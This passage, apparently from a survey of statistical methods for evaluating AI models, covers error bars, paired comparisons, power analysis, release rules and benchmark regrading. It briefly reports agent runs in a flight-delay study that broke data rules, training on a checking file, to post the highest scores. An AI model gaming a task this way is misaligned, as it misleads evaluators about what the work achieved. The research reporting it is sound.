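where the difficulties come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the system succeeds 73% of the time. On an item whose difficulty is 2 higher, it succeeds 27% of the time.

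Evaluators can add terms for other sources of variation. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and its statistical model has a term for each question and each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a term for each prompt, so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence.

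Keller and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* applies mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were narrower. NIST's summary, which has the same title, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the plain average over the questions gave the widest intervals, calculations that used repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

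Mixed models also provide information about the items. Chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond for these systems, and the question writers' difficulty ratings poorly predicted how hard the questions were for them. In BIG-Bench Hard, the systems averaged about 83% on both a task about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they answered each question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more from question to question. A system with the same average on both tasks would therefore have a higher pass^5 on the table task.

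The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The simple model assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, but real ones may not. A bell curve would fit the 100-item example badly because most of its items are either certain or impossible. The model also assumes that an item that is hard for one system is hard for all of them. Contamination breaks this assumption by making some items easy only for models that have seen them. A mixed model also can't turn questions collected for convenience into a random sample of a wider population.

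NIST acknowledges that the mixed model needs more assumptions than averaging does, but says evaluators can check some of them. The favourable results apply when the model is well specified. For a single headline score, an average with the correct standard error is easier to defend. The mixed model is most useful when evaluators want to learn about the items, or when many systems have answered the same ones.

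### Short tests and related items

Most error bars rely on the normal approximation, which takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. It works well with thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it can fail badly below a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.)

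If a system gets all 20 items right, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids both absurdities. For a proportion *p̂* out of *n* items, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives about 84% to 99.9% for the perfect score.

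Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. These simulations had one attempt per item, so an evaluator can't simply enter five runs of 20 items into the Wilson formula as 100 results.

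Items that resemble one another cause the same problem as repeated attempts. If a reading test asks five questions about each of 20 passages, a system that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. If results within each group of *g* items have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent items. With *g* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, this factor is 2.2, so the average over the 100 questions is about as precise as an average over 45 independent ones. The near-copies among the malicious Skills described earlier have a similar effect.

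An evaluator can account for the correlation between questions about the same passage by using clustered standard errors. But these also rely on the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were too narrow when the test was small. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own success rate.

### Continuous scores and their tails

Graders score many results by degree, such as how much faster an agent's program runs or how much better its model predicts. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends reporting the average, its confidence interval and the standard deviation between attempts. More attempts narrow the confidence interval but do not make the system's results more consistent. In Ortin's invented example, two models have similar average success rates (0.53 and 0.54), but one has twice the standard deviation between runs. A customer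 who will use the model once may care more about that difference than about the averages.

The best data on a continuous score come from a study of one machine-learning task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each delivered program on a million flights no agent had seen, using the AUC, which is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

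One study combined three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. With rule-breaking runs excluded, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger, at 0.0107. A single run's score therefore depended about as much on run-to-run variation as on the choice of pairing.

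Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five of the ten trained on a labelled file that agents were allowed to use only for checking their work. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Removing the ten runs cut the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gap between the highest and lowest averages. An evaluator who looked only at averages could have missed the problem, and a team that kept the best-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules.

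Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also worked out what a team gains by rejecting the rule-breaking attempts and keeping the best of the rest:

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

This is similar to pass@k for a continuous score. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile about three times as much as the 95th, so the extra attempts mainly protected the team from a bad result.

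Estimating how often a rare event happens takes many more runs than estimating an average. Two of the pairings broke no rules in 52 runs, but the Wilson interval for 0 out of 52 extends to about 7%. A system that breaks the rules once in 20 runs could have produced the same result.

The 52 runs also provide no evidence about other tasks, because *B* cannot be estimated from one item. Even on the same task, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored them on flights from the following year.

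### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
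| Consistency | How much the outcomes, the kinds of action, their order and the resources used vary between identical attempts |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, by three methods |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

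For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With enough attempts, its average over the tasks equals 1 − 4*W*, which is 0.8 in the worked example.

The metric is too high with only five attempts per task, the number used in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues. A coin-toss item averages 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses can never split evenly and often split quite unevenly. The worked example would be 0.84, so figures based on different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

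Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

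Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But a consistency score is misleading unless it is read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. Higher accuracy can even reduce consistency, when an agent starts to succeed some of the time at tasks it always failed before.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights, which Rabanser and colleagues admit is a subjective choice. They leave safety out because good scores elsewhere could hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The finding of slow progress comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, so it may not hold for other kinds of work.

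### Humanity's First Exam

More recent models can be very accurate on easy questions without being fully dependable. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al.) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

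The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of a family's four questions four times. The estimate for each question is the number of ways to choose four correct answers from its six attempts, divided by the 15 ways to choose any four. The family's score is the product of its four estimates, so one wrong answer among its 24 attempts cuts the score from 1 to 1/3.

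The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% on family pass^4, partly because it refused to answer 1.6% of the time and each refusal counted as a failure.

If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it usually got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

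The variants were useful because failing one question in a family was only weakly related to failing the others. When one of the better models fell short of a perfect score on a family, it usually had trouble with just one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused little trouble. A benchmark with only one question from that family could have made the models look strong or weak, depending on which question it used.

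About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped little. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam contains more traps than everyday use does, and the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Four people tried the original question in each family. Their individual accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. Nobody measured how a person would do on 16 answers in a row, so the 86% result on that measure can't be compared with human reliability.

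## Deciding whether two results differ

A comparison of two systems can be more precise than either system's score if both answer the same questions. Suppose system A answers 280 of 400 questions correctly (70%) and system B answers 296 (74%). If they had answered different sets of 400 questions, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from −2.2 to +10.2 percentage points, so A might be the better system.

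Now suppose A and B took the same test and got the same result on 360 items. Of the other 40 items, B alone got 28 right and A alone got 12 right. The evaluator can analyse the difference on each item instead of the two totals, which narrows the interval to between 0.9 and 7.1 points. B's lead is still 4 points, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

The exact McNemar test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies to results on shared items, uses only those 40 items. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would happen about 1.7% of the time.

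### Why pairing narrows the interval

Let *A* and *B* be the two systems' scores on an item, and let *Ā* and *B̄* be their averages over all items. The variance of the difference is the average of [(*A* − *Ā*) − (*B* − *B̄*)]². Multiplying out the square gives

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is the average of (*A* − *Ā*)(*B* − *B̄*). It is positive when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, both were right on 268 items, or 67%, so the covariance is 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.152. The two variances, 0.210 and 0.192, add up to 0.402. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.098, about a quarter of that sum, so the standard error roughly halves.

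Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended paired analysis for language models and called the gain in precision "free", since it needs no extra runs. If both systems have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Readers can't calculate a paired interval from two published scores and their error bars. They need the results for each item, or at least the correlation between the two sets of results. Miller asks developers to publish that correlation along with the difference in scores and its standard error.

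### Why repeated runs help a comparison more than a score

Pairing cancels the difficulty that the systems share, but it does not cancel luck, because A's luck on an item is independent of B's. Let *D* be the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the systems' chances of success. With *N* items, *R* runs of each system and within-item variances *W*_A and *W*_B, the variance of the average difference is

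*D*/*N* + (*W*_A + *W*_B)/(*NR*)

This resembles the formula for a single score on new items, but *D* replaces the between-item variance and is usually much smaller. For example, *D* is zero if a second system matches the chance of success on each item of the earlier system, which had 60 certain items, 20 even ones and 20 impossible ones. If the two systems took separate tests of this kind, the standard error of the gap would be 6.5 points with one run each and 5.8 with five. On a shared test, it would be 3.2 points with one run and 1.4 with five.

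In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. In most cases, random variation in the models' answers to each question contributed more to the uncertainty of a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Wang thinks this is because language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions are hard for models of similar ability.

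His example is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, and two typical models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

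Either method alone cuts the smallest significant gap by about a quarter, and the two together cut it by at least 60%. A true gap equal to one of these thresholds would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

The comparisons also produced a rule of thumb for readers who have only the headline scores. When two models of similar accuracy each answer every question once, the paired standard error of the gap is roughly the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two agents that each solve about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is not significant. The rule works less well for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, because their correct answers overlap less. Wang's data covered only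 answers marked right or wrong.

### When averaging stops helping

More runs shrink only the second term of the formula. Once (*W*_A + *W*_B)/*R* is well below *D*, the evaluator needs more items.

Wang tracked two training runs that began from the same saved model and tested both on SWE-bench Verified as they progressed. An unpaired analysis did not distinguish them. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from randomness between runs, so the two would become equal after averaging about 36 evaluation runs. Beyond that, even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only another 29%.

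Repeating an evaluation can help much more when the evaluator wants a comparison than when they want a single score on new problems. For a single score, Zhou and colleagues found that repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the typical model. For the gap between the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, unlimited evaluation runs would make the interval about six times narrower than one run does.

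Pairing and repetition can't make up for too few test items. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on 99 problems, using paired comparisons and five runs each, but 12 of the 15 gaps between adjacent models remained unresolved, including those among the top three. The models differed too little for 99 problems to separate most of them.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for more runs. On the CRUXEval test, Wang found that most of the variance came from randomness in the model's answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller explains why with a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions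 from 1/12 to 1/4, which more runs cannot reduce.

Enough averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough attempts, an evaluator can be sure that the second is better. But a user who asked either model each question many times and took the most common answer would get every question right. An evaluator therefore has to decide separately how large a difference must be to matter.

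### Comparing a system with itself

A good test of the whole procedure is to compare a system with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain zero, and any significant difference is a false alarm. The two sets of answers have to come from separate runs, because copying one set would guarantee a difference of zero.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero. The model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others. If they had trained the model between the two tests, they might have reported that training did more harm than good. When they took 128 answers per problem and ignored small movements around a 50% success rate, only one problem changed.

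They also showed that one self-comparison may not be enough. Some researchers count a problem as newly solvable if the original model fails all *k* attempts and the trained one succeeds at least once. With 128 attempts, comparing the unchanged model with itself produced seven such gains among 25 competition problems. Each gain rested on a single success, so requiring two successes removed all seven. But the team had eleven separate evaluations of the unchanged model, one from the start of each training experiment. Across all ordered pairs of these evaluations, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains, and 13.6% in the worst pair.

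*Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a way to check, without new runs, how often an analysis finds false differences between models. For each item, a program shuffles which model received which score. This keeps the real items but makes all the models equally good, so any difference the analysis finds is false. With 200 shuffles on each of four benchmarks, between 5% and 7% of the shuffles produced at least one false difference, close to the intended 5%.

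A procedure that never finds a difference would pass all these tests, so an evaluator also needs a case where the system has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, created such cases by training two small open models on medical advice and varying how much of it was harmful. His test compares a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, before and after a change. It found no difference between two samples of the same model, and it could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

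One of the two models reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. An evaluator who had compared the models only with reasoning on would have missed a real change, even with a flawless statistical analysis.

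### A release decision

A company that wants to replace its current system with a cheaper one must first decide the largest drop in accuracy it would accept, which statisticians call the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* derives the margin from the smallest difference of practical interest and fixes it before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the company could pick whatever margin the new system happened to meet.

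With a margin of 2 points, the steps would be:

1. Choose enough items and runs to give an acceptable system a good chance of passing.
2. Run both systems on the same items, with the same harness, resource limits and graders. Alternating between them helps, because a busy server will then affect both.
3. Compute the paired 95% interval for the new system's score minus the old one's.
4. Decide according to where the whole interval lies.

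The table gives an example of each result.

| Interval for new minus old, in points | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to +2.4 | Not worse by the margin | Release |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | Not worse by the margin, but slightly worse | Release, since the company agreed to accept such a drop |
| −6.1 to −2.5 | Worse by more than the margin | Reject |
| −3.4 to +1.0 | Undecided | Keep the old system |

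Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a similar set of verdicts for testing agents after an update: pass, fail and inconclusive. Ordinary software tests can only pass or fail, even when the evidence is too weak to support either verdict.

The undecided interval in the table contains zero, so a company might release the new system on the grounds that the test found no significant decline. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, illustrate the risk with an example in which the new model is really 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires the whole interval to clear the margin. The first rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets noisier,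 so a company could get almost any model through it by running a small enough test.

The stricter rule often rejects good systems when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small models that recognise handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points for each digit. In one experiment, extra training slightly raised average accuracy, but none of the proposed replacements passed. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a cautious method that makes few assumptions about the scores. With 36 images, the method's margin of error at the 5% level is about 41 points, so a replacement would have needed a very large improvement to pass.

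A company also cannot keep the old system if the provider is about to withdraw the model it uses. The company then has to choose the best available replacement, and can use the test only to learn what to expect.

An average can hide a serious decline for some users, as when a translation system improves in most languages but gets much worse in one. A company can set a margin for each group and release the system only if every group passes. The test for each group doesn't need to be stricter, because a system that harms one group would still have to pass that group's test to be released. But as the number of groups grows, a good system becomes more likely to fail at least one test.

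### How many runs a decision needs

A power analysis estimates how much data a test needs to detect a given difference. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula for the number of runs per system:

*n* = 2[(1.96 + 0.84)*σ*/*Δ*]²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a system's score from run to run, and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving *Δ* quadruples the number of runs needed. With the median *σ* of 1.5 points from their SWE-bench Verified experiments, the formula gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

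The same formula works for the release decision if *Δ* is the distance between the true difference and the margin. With a margin of 2 points, two equally good systems need 9 runs each for an 80% chance that the new one passes. They need 4 runs each if the new system is 1 point better, and 36 each if it is 1 point worse.

These figures are based on an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which means missing it one time in five. They also depend on *σ* being known and equal for both systems. In the experiments, *σ* ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 2-point difference could take from 2 to 13 runs. A team's own measurement would also be uncertain. If it measured *σ* = 1.5 from ten runs of its agent, the 95% interval for the true value would be about 1.0 to 2.7.

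Bjarnason and colleagues also assume that scores follow a bell curve, and 11 of their 12 sets of ten runs were consistent with this. Ten runs are too few to reveal most departures from a bell curve, but scores averaged over 500 tasks should roughly follow one anyway.

A more important limitation is that the formula includes only variation between runs, so it applies to differences on these 500 tasks. A claim about bug fixing in general also requires the *D*/*N* term. If *D* were 0.05, that term alone would give a standard error of 1 point. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would then need a true difference of about 2.8 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

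Shorter tests need more runs and larger score gaps to show that two systems differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for the 30 problems of AIME'24. They retested several methods meant to improve a small reasoning model, and the gains all fell within the range of scores the original model got with different random seeds. The methods may still have helped, because an average over many runs can rise by less than single runs vary, but a single run could not have shown such an improvement.

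### Stopping early

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's performance takes about 100 attempts per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per attempt, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000, so evaluators would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear.

Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping once it excludes zero increases the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that such intervals may be invalid when the data determine the stopping time, and uses "anytime-valid" intervals, which allow continual checking but are wider than ordinary intervals for the same data.

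Another option is the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. The evaluator specifies two hypotheses, such as success rates of 90% and 80%. After each attempt, the test compares how probable the results so far would be under each hypothesis, and it stops when they are sufficiently more probable under one than the other. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, this reduced the number of attempts by 78%. The reduction is smaller when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, because it takes more attempts for the results to clearly favor either one.

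A third approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with Bayesian credible intervals. Such an interval contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned attempts each, the program stopped once a 97% interval was narrow enough or had almost stopped shrinking. It skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the final score differed from that of the full run by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

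The method requires items in random order, because if the easy questions came first, the program might stop before it reached the hard ones. It also needs more data when a system almost always fails, since one rare success may be the most important finding in a test of dangerous capabilities. When estimated performance is below 1%, the program therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop.

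Pilditch's rule concerns the precision of each system's score. Two scores, each accurate to within 2.5 points, are not precise enough to show whether one system is 2 points worse than the other. For a release decision, both systems should attempt the same items, and the stopping rule should apply to the paired difference between their scores.

### Retries and multiple comparisons

Rerunning a failed test and accepting any pass makes a team more likely to release a system that should fail. Suppose such a system has a 20% chance of passing each time. If the team allows three independent tries, the chance of a wrong release is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. If the chance of passing is 2.5%, ten independent tries give a 22% chance of a wrong release. Tries on the same items are not fully independent, so the increase would be smaller.

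Under the procedure Zhang and colleagues recommend, a failure ends the attempt and the company keeps the old system. To test an improved version of the new system, the developers need either fresh test items or a plan, made beforehand, that divides the permitted error among several attempts. For example, a company that accepts a 5% total risk could allow 1% for each of five attempts. Rerunning a test after a server crash is reasonable if the rule for doing so was set before the results came in. A team can also collect more runs after an undecided result if it analyses them together with the earlier ones, using a method that accounts for the repeated analysis.

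If a test allows each new system to be 2 points worse than the last, five releases could lower performance by 10 points without any of them failing. Comparing every new system with the same fixed reference prevents this, as long as the reference still runs or the company has kept its outputs.

Testing many candidates at once is another form of retrying. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test could be released, the procedure released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates, reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing only that one also works, without requiring a stricter test.

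Leaderboards also need a correction for multiple comparisons, because readers use them to make many comparisons at once. With 20 independent comparisons of equally good systems at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. The Bonferroni correction controls that chance but makes real differences harder to detect. To find which of hundreds of items have changed, Xu and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the changes reported. *evalci* (2026), a program for analysing evaluation results, applied a correction to one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

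## Changing items or graders while keeping results comparable

A fair comparison of two systems requires the same test, marked in the same way. This gets harder as a test ages, because its maintainers keep finding faults in it. Repairing a faulty item makes new scores more accurate, because the test stops marking right answers wrong, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones.

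Leaving a known error in place makes some sense for detecting change, because an error that affects two runs equally cancels out of the difference between them. However, such an error usually lowers strong systems' scores more than weak ones'. Suppose that 10 of a test's 100 items reject every correct answer. A system that can solve half the tasks loses 5 points and scores 45%, while one that can solve all of them loses 10 points and scores 90%. Leaving the errors in place keeps the series of scores continuous but understates progress, because the gap between these two systems appears as 45 points instead of 50 and no system can score above 90%.

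### Four responses to a correction

Maintainers who correct a test can deal with the old scores in four ways.

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade the stored outputs | Complete outputs, with any files or databases that the grader inspects | The outputs are gone, or the correction changed what the system saw |
| Rerun the old systems on the new version | Access to each model and its scaffold, and money | A provider has withdrawn the model |
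| Run a few common systems, called anchors, on both versions and estimate the shift | Several systems that still work, and both versions in working order | No system can take both versions, or the shift varies unpredictably between systems |
| Start a new series | A new version number | Always possible, but old and new scores can't be compared |

The choice depends mainly on what the correction changed. As with AusClinBench, stored replies remain valid if the answer key changed, but not if the prompt did.

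Re-grading usually takes the fewest resources and adds no new randomness from the system, but it requires saved outputs. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a method for creating agent benchmarks, did not store the code patches that its agents wrote, so testing a grader again meant running the models on new tasks. Only 52 tasks had results for all four models. For two of the pairs of models being compared, results differed on only 3 and 7 of those tasks, which was too few to resolve a difference of 5 points.

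Reruns are also getting more expensive. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year as tasks get longer. A rerun produces new outputs, so part of any difference from the old score is due to chance.

### How far re-grading can move a score

Masters and colleagues took published outputs from several benchmarks and scored them under different rules, without running any model again.

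| Benchmark | What they varied | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | The program that runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | The same | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Comparing the final database or the agent's actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Counting above-median results or only gold medals | 20.9 |

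The figure for MLE-bench is less alarming than it looks, because an above-median result and a gold medal are different achievements. The τ-bench result is more troubling, because both rules are meant to determine whether the agent did the job, yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places depending on which rule the evaluator uses. A correction is more likely to change the ranking on an agent benchmark than on a short-answer one, because grading an agent's work involves more decisions.

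### Three re-gradings of τ²-bench

τ²-bench has a command that re-grades old conversations under new code, so that old and new results can stay in one table. Liu installed four versions of the evaluation software side by side and used them to re-grade public files. Combining the code from one release with the task data from another showed which of the two had caused each change.

The maintainers handled the correction to the banking tasks in release 1.0.1 well. They warned that scores from before and after it would not be comparable, explained that the fixes would raise scores with one possible exception, and published the leaderboard with both old and new scores. Liu's re-grading found no pass that became a fail. Even so, the correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among the 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

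Release 1.0.0 changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The maintainers listed these changes but did not warn that they affected comparability. When Liu re-graded four older files, the verdict changed for 77 of 800 conversations, in both directions. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. The new criteria may well be better, but comparing a re-graded file with one graded under the old criteria would mix two standards.

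In the telecom tasks, the re-grading itself went wrong. The simulated customer in these tasks also has tools, which the agent uses itself when it works alone in "solo mode". The command identified solo-mode files by one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with another name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed action that needed one of them failed. Since release 1.0.1, the command has printed a warning in such cases and carried on, so it compared the wrong final states and still reported a score.

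The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause. Few people would believe an 82-point drop, but if the missing tools had mattered in only a few tasks, the scores might have fallen by three or four points, and readers could have mistaken that for a genuine correction.

### Pinned evaluators and lists of changed verdicts

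Liu recommends pinning the evaluator, which means publishing every score with the exact version of the grading code and task data that produced it. Readers can then see when two scores came from different graders, but not how much the difference affected the scores, so Liu also asks maintainers to publish how each re-grading changes the result of each task.

A list of changed verdicts shows changes that cancel out in the average, as most did when Yorke reran a judge. A reviewer can read the affected conversations and decide whether the new verdicts are better. If some verdicts changed on tasks that nobody meant to correct, the re-grading probably has a fault.

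Liu also proposes that the command stop if too many replayed actions return results that differ from those recorded in the file. That rule would have caught the telecom error. A contributor has submitted code that counts the mismatches and adds an optional limit, but the maintainers had not adopted it by early November 2026.

### Replacing a judge

Evaluators can keep using the same version of their grading code indefinitely, but they can't do this with a hosted judge model. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests most widely available models, changed the judges on three tests in its Intelligence Index. It replaced GPT-4o and two other older models with GPT-5.6 Luna, which had agreed well with human judgements. The company moved all published scores to the new version. Most changed by less than a point, the largest rise was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed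 at the top. But the company also updated a banking test in the same release, so the published figures don't separate the effects of the new judge and the new tasks.

Even a change that doesn't affect the ranking of models can affect a decision based on a fixed threshold. In *Benchmark Factory*, using a grader from a different model family changed the level of the scores but not the order of the models. A company that releases a system only if it scores above 80% would need to reset that threshold after such a change.

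### How much of the rise on WorkBench came from the test

A correction that changes the tasks themselves requires running the systems again. WorkBench, first published in 2024, has 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and booking meetings. Its grader compares the final state of a simulated workplace with the correct one. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) describe the faults they corrected. Some prompts used "more than" where the answer key had been computed for "less than". In a task about finding who had the fewest overdue tasks, the key ignored everyone who had none. Another task required the agent to move a meeting so that it ended at 18:30, although the prompt prohibited meetings from ending after 18:00, and the grader failed any agent that refused.

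They tested GPT-4 the same way on both versions, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one. Since the model was the same, the eight-point difference came from the corrections. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two runs of 690 tasks would rarely differ by that much even if every task were a coin toss.

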